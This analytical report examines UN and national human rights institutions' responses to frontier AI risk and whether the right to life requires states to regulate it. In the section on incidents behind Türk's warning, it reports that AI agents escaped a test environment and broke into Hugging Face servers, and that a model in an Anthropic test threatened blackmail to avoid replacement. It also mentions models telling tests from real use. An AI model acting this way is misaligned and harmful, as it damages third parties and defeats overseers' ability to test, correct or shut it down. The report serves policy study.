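Paragraph 25 covers companies, including "developers and deployers of AI systems". It relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and calls for human rights due diligence, in which a company looks for and addresses harm it might do to people's rights. For the developer of a large language model, that could include testing whether the model gives useful help with a lethal attack.

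The paragraph could therefore cover catastrophic misuse, but nothing in it would prompt a developer to consider it. The members ask companies to "regularly assess high-risk AI systems" without defining high risk. They then focus on complaint procedures for individuals.

They also stopped short of what Türk asked. In his speech to the conference, he urged NHRIs to campaign for mandatory human rights due diligence in the design, development and deployment of AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred digital governance at GANHRI conference*. In the draft, the members call for mandatory impact assessments only where public authorities use the technology, and say that private companies "should" exercise due diligence. They also want comprehensive laws on digital technology, which might make due diligence a legal duty for companies, but they leave this to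 each state.

### Guidance on the institutions' own systems

In March 2026 GANHRI, the UN Development Programme and Türk's office issued a guide to help NHRIs modernise their technology, with funding from Norway. NHRIs from Honduras, Malawi, Nepal, Nigeria, Oman, Palestine and Uruguay advised on it, according to GANHRI's *Two new tools to support NHRIs on digital transformation and environmental rights*. Their involvement makes this technical guide more interesting, because their views on AI rarely reach English-speaking readers.

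Nettman and Dhaif (2026), in *Digital Readiness Toolkit for National Human Rights Institutions*, explain how an institution can assess its equipment, staff and rules before it buys or builds a system for handling complaints. They want institutions to watch for four dangers when they use AI themselves:

- software that sorts complaints may be biased, or may give results that nobody can explain to the complainant;
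- sensitive data may leak to the company that supplies the AI;
- someone may manipulate the system to distort an investigation;
- the AI may produce false statements that look plausible.

An institution in a country with a repressive police force might use a language model to summarise complaints and mark the urgent ones. If it sent a torture victim's statement to an outside company's servers, the police might find a way to obtain the statement, and a leak could be fatal for a witness in hiding. Nettman and Dhaif give good advice for such an institution. They would forbid staff to send such material to an external model without a strict agreement on data processing, and would require a member of staff to check every summary in case the model had added a false detail. A record of activity on the system could also help staff notice if officers filed hundreds of false complaints to bury the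 real ones.

The chapters on risk and on AI do not discuss catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The "manipulation" they describe is an attack on an institution's own records. Nettman and Dhaif suggest that advanced institutions might use AI for early warning by looking for trends in past complaints. Such a system could show that evictions are rising in one district, but it could not warn of an unprecedented disaster because no past complaints would mention it.

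The guide also shows how limited some institutions' resources are. Pakistan's National Commission for Human Rights had a backlog of more than 10,000 complaints, and its offices had reported to headquarters through WhatsApp. It recruited its first full-time technology officer only in 2023 or 2024. An institution in that position has more urgent work than studying the most capable AI models, and it would need outside help to study them.

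A second guide, a brief that GANHRI wrote with UNESCO, appeared in September 2026 during a session of the UN Human Rights Council. GANHRI describes it as practical guidance on using existing tools to monitor a country's digital environment and deal with the risks to human rights. That description is too general to show whether the brief covers any of the three subjects.

### The High Commissioner before September

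Türk's speech in April covered much the same harms as the draft statement. He spoke about surveillance, hate speech, online violence against women in public life and the use of digital technology in war. He wanted NHRIs to document such harms, use the evidence to hold people accountable under existing laws, and help shape new ones. Digital Watch mentions no warning about the most capable models.

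On 18 June the High Commissioner's office published a report on what human rights law requires of states throughout the life of an AI system, from design to use. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* summarises the report's recommendations. States should continuously assess the effects on human rights, looking for harm that builds up across a group as well as harm to individuals. They should make sure that oversight bodies have the powers and money to monitor violations.

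The most relevant recommendation applies the precautionary principle, under which a government may act against a serious danger before it has full proof. Türk's office wants states not to use AI, or to prohibit its use, in policing, border control, welfare or military operations where they cannot effectively reduce its risks.

Under this rule, a border agency could not use software that predicts which travellers will commit crimes if tests cannot establish whether the software is biased. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that cannot establish whether its new model would help a novice make a weapon. But the examples in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary all concern AI deployed in particular settings, mostly by public bodies, and none concerns the release of a general-purpose model. The summary does mention cross-border risks and the combined effects of "multiple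 AI agents", though "agents" could mean either autonomous software or the various organisations involved.

### The speech of 7 September

Türk opened the autumn session of the Human Rights Council with a survey of the world's crises, starting with wars and then turning to threats he called unfamiliar and even unprecedented. According to the UN's transcript, *HRC63* (Türk, 2026), he said he shared industry insiders' concerns that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity". An edited version, UNOG Newsroom's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, omits this sentence but includes his demands.

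The High Commissioner wanted "cast iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI, and set out three minimum steps: agreement on red lines among countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains, independent verification, and much closer cooperation between companies on security. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) describes red lines as things the technology should never be permitted to do.

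Türk did not propose a specific red line. States might agree, for example, that nobody may release a model that teaches a novice to grow a dangerous virus. An independent verifier would then need access to each new model before release, people who know enough virology to judge its answers, and some way to stop a release that crossed the line. Including the supply chain could help with enforcement, because countries that make advanced chips could refuse to sell them to a developer that denied the verifier access.

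Türk's three steps would reduce the risk, but nobody currently knows how to give the guarantee he asked for. Testing can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out, because the tester may have asked the wrong questions. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that some models can tell a test from real use, which makes a clean result even less reliable.

### The incidents behind the warning

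Türk's two examples of AI that is "too powerful" were AI that escapes its testing environment and AI that blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. He did not name a system or company for either.

According to Katanich in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, his first example seemed to refer partly to an attack that came to light in July 2026. OpenAI's agents had left a supposedly controlled environment and broken into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. OpenAI later said the agents had run code on dozens of servers and gained full access to one. Anthropic and Meta had reported similar incidents during testing.

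The blackmail example probably has a different kind of origin, a test that Anthropic described in 2025. Its engineers gave a model a fictional job at a company that planned to replace it, along with emails suggesting that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. No real person was blackmailed, and Anthropic's engineers had designed the situation to leave the model few other options.

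The July attack is therefore the stronger evidence, since it harmed a real company that had not agreed to take part. It shows that a leading developer's containment can fail. The harm fell far short of human extinction, and on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, the attack looks more like a deviation than strict loss of control. For the larger claim, Türk relied on industry insiders, who know the technology better than he does but disagree about the danger.

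The attack probably explains much of the change in Türk's emphasis since the spring, but he did not say so. He still raised his earlier concerns. In the same passage he asked governments to consider the effects of AI on employment, democracy and the environment, and elsewhere in the speech he called for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. He had heard reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August. A month earlier, New Zealand's NHRI had worried that frontier risks might draw attention away from existing harms, but Türk addressed both.

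### The letter of 14 September

A week later Türk wrote to governments and AI developers. The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* quotes his call for states and companies to govern "advanced, frontier AI models" on the basis of international human rights law. That wording is more precise than anything in the speech about models.

Türk also warned in the letter that failures of autonomous AI systems could paralyse essential services, disrupt communications and destabilise critical infrastructure, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ*. He warned that whole populations could lose drinking water, heating and financial services, and wrote that AI was weakening the safeguards against weapons of mass destruction. The letter therefore covers both parts of frontier risk, since the infrastructure failures could come from loss of control and the weapons danger from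 catastrophic misuse.

Türk said these dangers threatened the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), which carries the UN's own news report. If an AI agent shut down a city's water supply, for example, hospitals could not clean their equipment and residents might drink from polluted rivers.

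Türk called voluntary self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient". He said the countries that host frontier developers should require them to report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence, and should have their models' abilities verified. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to test the most powerful general-purpose models and report serious incidents. But Türk identified companies in the United States and China as the leaders, and wanted the two countries to align their rules so that neither would gain by lowering its standards. He wrote that the host states have a "particular obligation" to hold these companies to account. Legally, that obligation depends on how far the right to life requires a state to act before harm occurs.

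An agreement on red lines would need both the American and Chinese governments, and each had reason to suspect that the other would benefit more. Two days before the letter, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed that companies slow the pace of development. Türk welcomed the idea, but Donald Trump opposed it. Newsbeast reported that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times treated it as a tactic to preserve America's lead, because Amodei also favoured tighter controls on exports to China. China's foreign ministry called for cooperation instead of confrontation.

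### A European comparison

The Council of Europe's own Commissioner for Human Rights, Michael O'Flaherty, published a report on AI in October 2025 after consulting experts that May. *The human line* (2025), the Council of Europe's notice announcing the report, lists "agentic" AI in security contexts among the urgent threats. The notice does not explain whether the experts feared that agents would escape control, make unlawful decisions or help an attacker. Other threats include detailed profiling, companion chatbots that leave people more isolated, and language models that fill public debate with subtly inaccurate information.

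O'Flaherty's report also calls for clear rules on who is liable for harm from general-purpose AI. Liability can make developers more careful because they have to pay for the damage their models cause. It works less well for a catastrophe, partly because some of the people owed compensation would be dead. A company worth €100 billion also cannot pay for €10 trillion of damage, so even a perfect liability law would give it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

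O'Flaherty called Europe's legal framework "robust" and thought the immediate challenge was to put it into practice. Türk thought governments had talked about regulation but done too little. The two men were speaking about different places, since most leading developers are outside Europe. O'Flaherty also wrote nine months before the attack on Hugging Face.

The table applies the three questions to these texts.

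| Text | General-purpose models | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Flaherty's report, October 2025 | Subject of a recommendation, on liability | Open | Open, though agents are named |
| Toolkit for NHRIs, March 2026 | Analysed, as tools for the institutions | Absent from the chapters on risk and AI | Absent from the same chapters |
| GANHRI's draft statement, April 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
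| Türk's speech to GANHRI, April 2026 | Open | Open | Open |
| UN human rights office's report, June 2026 | Open | Open | Open |
| Türk's speech, 7 September 2026 | Named, as "advanced AI" | Absent | Subject of a recommendation |
| Türk's letter, 14 September 2026 | Subject of a recommendation | At least named | Subject of a recommendation |
| UNESCO-GANHRI brief, September 2026 | Open | Open | Open |

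### Whether NHRIs have replied

No public reply to Türk's warning is known from GANHRI, a regional network or any single NHRI. On 25 October 2026, GANHRI's home page featured the new brief, the annual report and its priorities for the Human Rights Council, which included a resolution on NHRIs that Australia and Timor-Leste led. The page did not mention the speech or the letter.

This is weak evidence. A home page shows only a few highlights, and an institution may have replied in a language other than English or written privately to its government. Less than seven weeks had passed since the speech and less than six since the letter. Türk had addressed the letter to states and companies, so NHRIs had no particular reason to answer it. A joint position would take longer, as GANHRI's members had already held their annual meeting in the spring.

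The United States and China do not have NHRIs, so no such institution can raise the letter with the two governments that matter most to its aims. An NHRI in Britain, South Korea or India could still ask its own government to support red lines at the United Nations.

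## Whether human rights law reaches catastrophic AI risk

In his letter of September 2026, Türk treated the control of frontier AI as a duty that states already have under human rights law. The best legal basis for such a duty is the right to life, and the argument has five steps:

1. States must protect people's lives as well as refrain from killing them.
2. This duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats from private people and companies.
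3. Some developments in AI are a reasonably foreseeable threat to life.
4. States must therefore regulate those developments.
5. A national human rights institution may tell its government so.

Courts and UN bodies accept that states must protect life, including from threats posed by private actors. It is easier to argue that catastrophic misuse of AI is a foreseeable threat than that loss of control is. If AI is a foreseeable threat, the law supports a duty to test models and supervise their developers more strongly than a duty to ban the models.

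### General Comment 36

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, protects the right to life. The Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors the treaty, publishes "general comments" on how to interpret it. These comments carry considerable authority but do not bind states. *General comment No. 36*, from 2018, covers Article 6.

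The Committee wrote that states must adopt laws or other measures to protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private persons and companies. A state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. But the duty is one of due diligence. The state must take reasonable measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on it, so it would not violate the Covenant every time someone misused a chatbot.

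States should also address general conditions in society that threaten life directly, such as gun violence, industrial accidents and disease. Nobody can identify accident victims in advance, so this part of the duty does not depend on identifiable victims. The UN Human Rights Committee added that states should, when necessary, have plans for disasters such as radioactive accidents and "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". It was therefore considering one form of catastrophic misuse four years before ChatGPT's release, though it did not mention AI and asked more for preparation than prevention.

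The passage on weapons of mass destruction is the strongest basis in the text for a duty to prevent catastrophic misuse. States must take all necessary measures to stop these weapons from spreading, including to non-state actors such as terrorist groups. Lawyers generally count biological weapons as weapons of mass destruction, so if a model gives a terrorist group substantial help in acquiring one, restricting that help is a way to prevent the acquisition. A government could reply that the passage mentions nuclear weapons in particular and refers to states' existing international obligations, and that the weapons treaties do not cover language models.

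There is no such passage on loss of control, and the closest one is about autonomous weapons. The Committee thought states should not develop them and put them into operation unless their use had been shown to respect the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the weapon, but it does not cover a commercial model that was not designed as a weapon.

The Committee wrote that climate change and other environmental damage threaten the ability of "present and future generations" to enjoy the right to life. It wanted states to pay due regard to the precautionary approach, which means acting before full proof is available. The Committee recommended this approach only for the environment, though advocates of AI regulation would like to extend it to AI.

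### The "real and immediate risk" test

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects life, and the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights bind the states concerned. According to the Court's *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which its registry prepared, a state must have a framework of rules to protect life, and in some circumstances its authorities must also take practical steps to protect people from a particular danger.

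The test for those practical steps comes from *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher became obsessed with a pupil and eventually shot the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs. The Court held that a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, that someone else's crime posed a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life and did not take reasonable measures to avoid it. The family lost because the Court was not satisfied that the police should have recognised such a risk in time.

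The Court does not expect police to prevent every crime, and it judges them on what they knew at the time. But it has extended the duty to attacks on people whom nobody could have identified beforehand. In 2008 a student in Finland killed ten people at his college. The police had seen his online posts, which contained no specific threat, and had let him keep his gun. In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020) the Court held that guns are so dangerous that a state must have effective safeguards against their misuse and apply them rigorously, and that Finland had failed to do so.

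This case resembles catastrophic misuse of AI in that it involved a private attacker, a dangerous tool and victims whom nobody could have identified in advance. The main difference is that the police knew about this student and his gun, whereas a government is unlikely to know which of a chatbot's many users is planning an attack.

Immediacy is harder to show. In a post about a suicide, Strasbourg Observers (2025) criticised the Court for considering only the last days of the victim's life, although the danger had been foreseeable for much longer. A court that looked only a few days ahead would not address the risk from a model that someone might misuse at any time in the next ten years.

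### Dangerous activities and natural disasters

The duty to have a framework of rules fits AI better. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip in 1993, which killed 39 people in the slum beside it two years after experts had warned the authorities. The Court held that states must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, and require those involved to take practical precautions.

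*Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) concerned mudslides that struck a town in the Caucasus after officials left damaged defences unrepaired. The Court found that the duty to protect life covers natural disasters too, although states have more leeway when a hazard is beyond human control. People build AI models, so a government could not claim that extra leeway.

Doughty Street Chambers' *Railway deaths and Article 2 ECHR* distinguishes the general duty to have systems that minimise risks to life from the duty to respond to a particular "real and immediate" risk. It quotes the Court's rule that a state which undertakes, organises or authorises a dangerous activity must reduce the risk to "a reasonable minimum". The Court also applies the duty to protect life to any activity, public or private, that may endanger life. The duty could therefore cover the training of a powerful model even if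 the government never authorised it, as would often be the case because most countries do not license AI.

Seminara (2017) observed in *Risk Regulation and the European Convention on Human Rights* that discussions of European risk regulation often overlook human rights law. *Öneryıldız* and *Budayeva* suggest that human rights law does regulate risk, but mostly after a disaster, since people had already died in both cases.

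The Court has been more cautious when the feared harm has not yet occurred. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), people living near a nuclear power station wanted a court to hear their objections to its licence. The European Court held that they had not shown a sufficiently specific and imminent danger. The case concerned access to a court, not the right to life, but it shows how the judges viewed an unlikely catastrophe. In *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), the Court decided that Article 2 did not protect former shipyard workers whose asbestos-related illnesses were not life-threatening and would not inevitably lead to cancer.

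### The climate judgment

Climate change raised the question of whether people can bring a human rights complaint about a danger that threatens almost everyone. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), four older women and an association with more than 2,000 members argued before the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming. The members' average age was 73, and heatwaves are especially dangerous for older people.

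The Court held that in climate cases Article 2 applies only if there is a "real and imminent" risk to life, which it defined as a serious, genuine and "sufficiently ascertainable" threat that is reasonably close to the applicant in place and time. An individual must also qualify as a victim, because the Convention does not allow anyone to sue on behalf of the public at large. Each of the four women therefore had to show that climate change exposed her to unusually intense harm and that she had a pressing need for individual protection, and none of them did.

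The European Court of Human Rights allowed the association to represent its members without proving that any of them would qualify as a victim individually. It then ruled that Switzerland had violated the Convention's Article 8, which protects private and family life. The Court's *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases* describes the right at stake as one to effective protection from serious effects of climate change on life, health and well-being.

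An association worried about AI could try the same approach, but its case would be weaker. The European Court of Human Rights relied on strong scientific evidence that heat was already killing people and on commitments states had made in climate treaties. Frontier AI has no comparable record of deaths and no comparable treaty. The Court also limited its reasoning on when associations can bring cases to climate change.

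A later case, *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), went further on the right to life. It was the first in which the Court found that pollution had led to a violation of Article 2, according to Francis Taylor Building's *Putting Out Fires*. For decades, criminal groups and others had dumped and burned waste around Naples, much of it hazardous. The Court accepted that the risk was imminent because the applicants had lived for a long time in places that the Italian authorities had officially identified as polluted. Private offenders had created much of the danger, as they might with AI, but in this case the authorities knew which areas were affected.

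### A worked example

The choice of test can determine which of two dangers a government should deal with first. Suppose, using invented figures, that an employer's hiring tool wrongly rejects 500 of 10,000 applicants, and that a new general-purpose model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths from such an attack is 100 a year (1,000,000 ÷ 10,000), although in almost every year nobody would die from one.

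Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should judge how severe a harm is by the same three criteria as the Danish method of impact assessment. If they cannot address every harm at once, they should start with the most severe harms and those that a late response could not remedy.

| Criterion | Hiring tool | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: how grave the harm is | Loss of a chance at a job | Death |
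| Scope: how many people it affects | 500 | 1,000,000, if the attack happens |
| Irremediability: how hard it is to put right | The employer can reassess or compensate applicants | Nobody can restore a life |

The model ranks first on all three criteria, but this ranking treats the attack as if it had happened. If we counted expected victims instead, the model's scope would be 100 people a year, fewer than the 500 rejected applicants, though each victim of an attack would suffer far graver harm. Ranking by severity alone would still put the model first if the chance of an attack were 1 in 10 billion. An assessor also needs a minimum level of plausibility, or every imaginable catastrophe would come before real discrimination.

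If "real and immediate" also covers harms other than death, the order reverses. The wrong rejections have already happened, and the employer's records could help identify the 500 people affected. The attack has no date or known victims. If it would kill a million people in a country of 70 million, the model adds about 1 in 700,000 to the average resident's yearly risk of death. No resident could easily show that this was a serious personal threat.

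Strictly speaking, the *Osman* test covers only risks to life, so the rejected applicants could not use it. They may still have a claim under discrimination or employment law, but the residents may have none until somebody attacks them.

The two rankings differ because severity depends on how bad the harm would be, while the European test depends on how imminent the harm is and whom it threatens. The duty to regulate dangerous activities avoids some of this conflict, since a government can make safety rules without knowing when the harm would occur or who the victims would be. If compulsory testing halved the chance of an attack, it would prevent an expected 50 deaths a year. A government would struggle to call such testing a disproportionate burden unless it were extremely expensive.

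### Uncertain probability

Nobody can calculate the chance of such an attack. If it were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million a year, expected deaths would range from 1,000 a year to one. Critics can reasonably object that the law should not impose duties based on a guess.

The Bletchley Declaration and the safeguards that AI developers added in 2025 are enough evidence to call the threat of catastrophic misuse foreseeable. For loss of control, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes similar escapes foreseeable, but experts disagree about whether they could lead to mass deaths.

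In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make the most thorough scholarly argument for a duty to regulate. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability of human extinction from AI, but argue that states must act anyway. In their view, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and human rights bodies have increasingly read it into the right to life. They cite the Human Rights Committee's passage on the environment, a similar opinion by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, and the European cases on dangerous activities. They conclude that the right to life must cover grave but uncertain threats from AI because it should protect people in practice.

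Their sources do not fully support their conclusion. The UN and Inter-American statements on precaution are about the environment, and the European cases mostly concern dangers that experts understood. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. But the Committee's majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. The case supports the idea that the Committee will consider distant threats, but it weakens the claim that a state must act on them now.

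They also suggest making developers prove that a model is safe before release, but concede that this reading of the precautionary principle does not have enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills. Because testing cannot rule out dangerous abilities, a strict version of the rule might prevent the release of any advanced model.

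A weaker interpretation of the precautionary principle, under which states may regulate without full proof but do not have to, is easier to defend. Druzin and colleagues point to trade rulings on asbestos and meat hormones that allowed governments to rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A government that restricted dangerous models could use the same reasoning if another country challenged its rules, even if human rights law did not require them.

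John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, opposes regulating AI for existential risk until regulators know more, because AI's benefits are certain while the danger is uncertain. Castro and McLaughlin similarly warn that precaution would slow innovation and economic growth. Druzin and colleagues reply that Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, though he would still want governments to choose the cheapest effective measures.

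These critics object to precaution as policy but do not directly answer the right-to-life argument. McGinnis's advice to wait is reasonable for expensive or irreversible restrictions. It is much less persuasive against testing and incident reporting, because regulators will not learn more unless someone collects the evidence. The European Court has held, in a domestic violence case, that adequately assessing a risk is part of the duty to prevent it. By analogy, a government that had received credible warnings about AI models could not excuse inaction by saying it had never investigated them.

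### Unknown victims and future people

The lack of an identifiable victim is a serious obstacle in court. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the individual complaints of four women who could describe how heatwaves affected them, so a resident who feared an attack by an unknown person using an unreleased model would almost certainly fail. The counterargument is that a state can have a duty even when nobody is able to sue over it. The Human Rights Committee expects governments to reduce road accidents and disease before any particular person complains.

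Another objection is that people who do not yet exist cannot hold rights. The Human Rights Committee mentioned future generations in its passage on the environment. In the climate judgment, the European Court of Human Rights wrote that states should also protect people whose rights may later be severely and irreversibly harmed. Neither text clearly gives an unborn person a legal claim.

The argument for regulating AI doesn't depend on whether human rights law protects future generations. If an attack happened next year, nearly all its victims would be people who are alive today, and the deaths of billions of living people are enough to engage the right to life. Future generations matter mainly to the claim that extinction would be much worse than the death of almost everyone, a difference that human rights law may not be able to account for.

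### Developers abroad

Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so a government elsewhere may doubt that it has a duty to control them or any power to do so. The UN Human Rights Committee places the main duty on the developers' home states, which must ensure that companies based in their territory do not endanger life abroad in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way.

This duty is hard to enforce against China and the United States, the two states that matter most. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. The United States has ratified it but rejects the Committee's view that the Covenant can apply outside a state's own territory. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Customary law does ban arbitrary killing, but it is less clear that it requires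 a state to regulate AI companies to protect foreigners.

The European Court takes a narrower view of duties across borders. On the same day as the Swiss judgment, it held that six young people in Portugal who had brought a complaint against their own country and 32 others were not within the jurisdiction of the other 32. By the same reasoning, a person in Lisbon probably could not use the Convention to challenge Germany's failure to regulate a German developer.

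People would still have claims on their own governments. Ireland, for example, can set conditions for selling a model in Ireland, prepare hospitals for an epidemic and press for an international agreement, even though it cannot supervise a laboratory in California. The Philippine human rights commission investigated fossil fuel companies' role in climate change, which shows that a national institution can examine harm that begins mostly abroad.

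### Limits set by other rights

A duty to protect life does not permit every protective measure. A state could reduce the risk of biological attacks by having police read every conversation with a chatbot, but this would severely invade people's privacy. In *Osman*, the European Court said that police must respect privacy and due process when they prevent crime. Laws that restrict what developers may publish, or what a model may tell its users, could also limit freedom of expression and scientific research.

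Restrictions on AI may also lead to deaths. Druzin and colleagues note that UNESCO encourages governments to use AI to protect the right to life, for instance by limiting disease outbreaks. If a rule delayed a model that could speed up the search for vaccines, the government would have to take into account the people who might die because of the delay.

These conflicts favour narrow measures. A requirement to test whether a few of the most capable models can help people develop biological weapons affects far fewer people than general surveillance, and it leaves developers free to release most products. A permanent ban on all advanced AI would need much stronger evidence. Druzin and colleagues leave open what form regulation should take, so a reader who accepts their argument must still choose between testing, licensing and a ban.

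### Other scholarship, and what an NHRI could say

Much of the other recent work on AI and the right to life concerns weapons or narrower uses. *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence* (Gomes Beirão and Wouters, 2024) applies the right to life to autonomous weapons in war and policing. The article appeared in a University of Ljubljana collection, which Sancin introduced as part of a research project on states' duties to protect life from AI. Hin-Yan Liu, whom Druzin and colleagues cite, doubts that human rights should be the only way to assess the harm AI does to people, and wants a wider range of protections. His caution is useful because a government could have good reasons to regulate AI even if no human rights treaty required it.

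Druzin and colleagues cite the Australian Human Rights Commission's 2021 report as an example of AI work that covers equality and other rights but not extinction. Their statement that no legal framework existed for existential AI risk is now partly out of date, because the EU has since published its Code of Practice, which covers loss of control.

An NHRI can advise a government without meeting the European Court's conditions, so it needs neither a victim nor a pending case. It could accurately write that the state must protect life from foreseeable threats from private actors, and that the Human Rights Committee expects states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. It could then ask whether anyone in government had assessed how much the latest models would help an attacker. It could not claim that an international human rights court has ordered a state to regulate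 frontier AI, because no such ruling is known.

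## Why the institutions' work centres on discrimination and due process

An NHRI can advise its government to protect people from catastrophic AI risk, but few NHRIs have mentioned the danger. There are six plausible explanations:

- their statutes and complaint powers come mainly from discrimination law;
- a complaint needs a complainant, and a respondent the institution can reach;
- they lack money, staff and technical skill;
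- governments and donors influence which subjects they study;
- they leave frontier risk to safety institutes and security agencies;
- they have decided that present harms should come first.

The laws of Australia, New Zealand and Britain give their human rights institutions stronger powers over discrimination than over most other threats to human rights. This explains more of the pattern than anything else on the list, although the laws do not stop the institutions from advising on frontier risk. Lack of skill and deliberate choice probably contribute too, but institutions so rarely explain an omission that nobody can measure how much.

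### Powers over complaints and powers to advise

The table compares the main powers in section 11 of the *Australian Human Rights Commission Act 1986* (as reproduced by AustLII), section 5 of New Zealand's *Human Rights Act 1993*, and sections 8 to 21 of Britain's *Equality Act 2006*.

| Power | Australia | New Zealand | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Tries to settle discrimination complaints by conciliation; a court can decide them afterwards | Helps to resolve discrimination disputes; a separate tribunal can decide them | Courts and tribunals decide them |
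| Inquiries | Any "act or practice" that may be contrary to a human right | "Any matter", governmental or not, that may involve an infringement of human rights | Any matter related to its equality and human rights duties |
| Advice on law | Reports to the minister, on its own initiative, on laws that Parliament should make | Reports to the Prime Minister on any matter affecting human rights | Advises on the likely effect of a proposed change in the law |
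| Guidance | Guidelines on avoiding breaches of human rights | Guidelines and voluntary codes on complying with the Act | General guidance on equality and human rights; statutory codes mainly on the Equality Act 2010 |

None of the three bodies issues binding decisions on complaints. Their complaint and enforcement powers still centre on discrimination law, while their advisory powers are much wider.

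The Australian Human Rights Commission lists five laws that give it responsibilities, and four of them are about discrimination based on race, sex, disability or age. The newer parts of the remaining law also concern discrimination. Its contents list on the Federal Register of Legislation shows one division on systemic discrimination and another, which provides for compliance notices, on the duty to prevent sex discrimination.

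The Australian inquiry power extends to "any human right", according to the Asia Pacific Forum's copy of the *Australian Human Rights Commission Act 1986*, but the Act's definitions largely confine an "act" to something done by or for the federal government, under a federal law or in a territory. A company in Sydney that releases a dangerous model would therefore usually fall outside this power, although a job applicant could bring a discrimination complaint against it.

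The power to report on new laws has no such limit. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a schedule to the Act, so the right to life is within the Commission's remit. The Commission can examine a bill for the minister only when asked, but it can propose a law on dangerous models at any time.

New Zealand's commission has the widest advisory powers of the three. It can comment publicly on anything that may affect human rights, even if no law recognises the right, and it can promote new international agreements. It could therefore support a treaty on red lines for AI. Its focus on equality comes from its structure. One of its five primary functions concerns human rights in general, and the others concern relations between groups, racial equality, equal employment opportunities and the rights of disabled people. The law also requires a commissioner for disability rights,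 one for equal employment and one for race relations. The Chief Commissioner can have at most four colleagues, so only one can have another speciality.

British law requires the EHRC to "enforce" the Equality Act 2010, but on human rights the EHRC must promote understanding, encourage good practice and encourage public authorities to comply with the Human Rights Act. It can investigate a company only if it suspects an unlawful act. Any notice it then issues must cite the provision of the Equality Act that the company broke, so it could not issue one to a developer whose model endangered everybody equally.

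The Equality and Human Rights Commission's power to hold inquiries is much looser. The Commission says it can start one without suspecting a breach of the law. It also has a duty to identify changes in society that "are expected to occur" and are relevant to its work. An inquiry into whether advanced AI threatens the right to life would fit both provisions.

These statutes explain why the institutions have enforced equality law and written so much guidance on it, but not why their general advice to governments omits catastrophic misuse and loss of control. France's CNCDH, for example, is a consultative body that does not decide discrimination complaints, yet its 2022 opinion on AI discussed neither risk.

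### The complaint about Facebook's job advertisements

Complaints can also influence what an institution learns about AI. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which hears discrimination cases, ruled on a complaint about Facebook job advertisements. The complaint was against Meta Platforms Ireland, which manages Facebook's advertising in Europe (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*).

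The complainants were Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation, and Global Witness, an international campaign group. They asked whether Facebook's advertising algorithm discriminated by gender and age, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

Global Witness had gathered the evidence by placing real job advertisements on Facebook in the Netherlands and five other countries. Men made up 90.9% of the audience for typically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for typically female jobs, such as preschool teacher. If equal numbers of men and women could have seen the ads for typically male jobs, a man was about ten times as likely as a woman to see one (90.9 ÷ 9.1). Meta said it did not let advertisers target job ads by gender, so the difference presumably came from the algorithm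 that chose the audience.

The complainants' law firm set out the Institute's reasoning in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. It had four steps:

1. Showing job advertisements to users is a "service" under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta must not discriminate when it does this.
2. The tests were enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one gender at a disadvantage.
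3. It was then for Meta to rebut the presumption. Meta accepted that the algorithm could use data on gender, and did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping.
4. Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and correct it, and had not shown that it did so.

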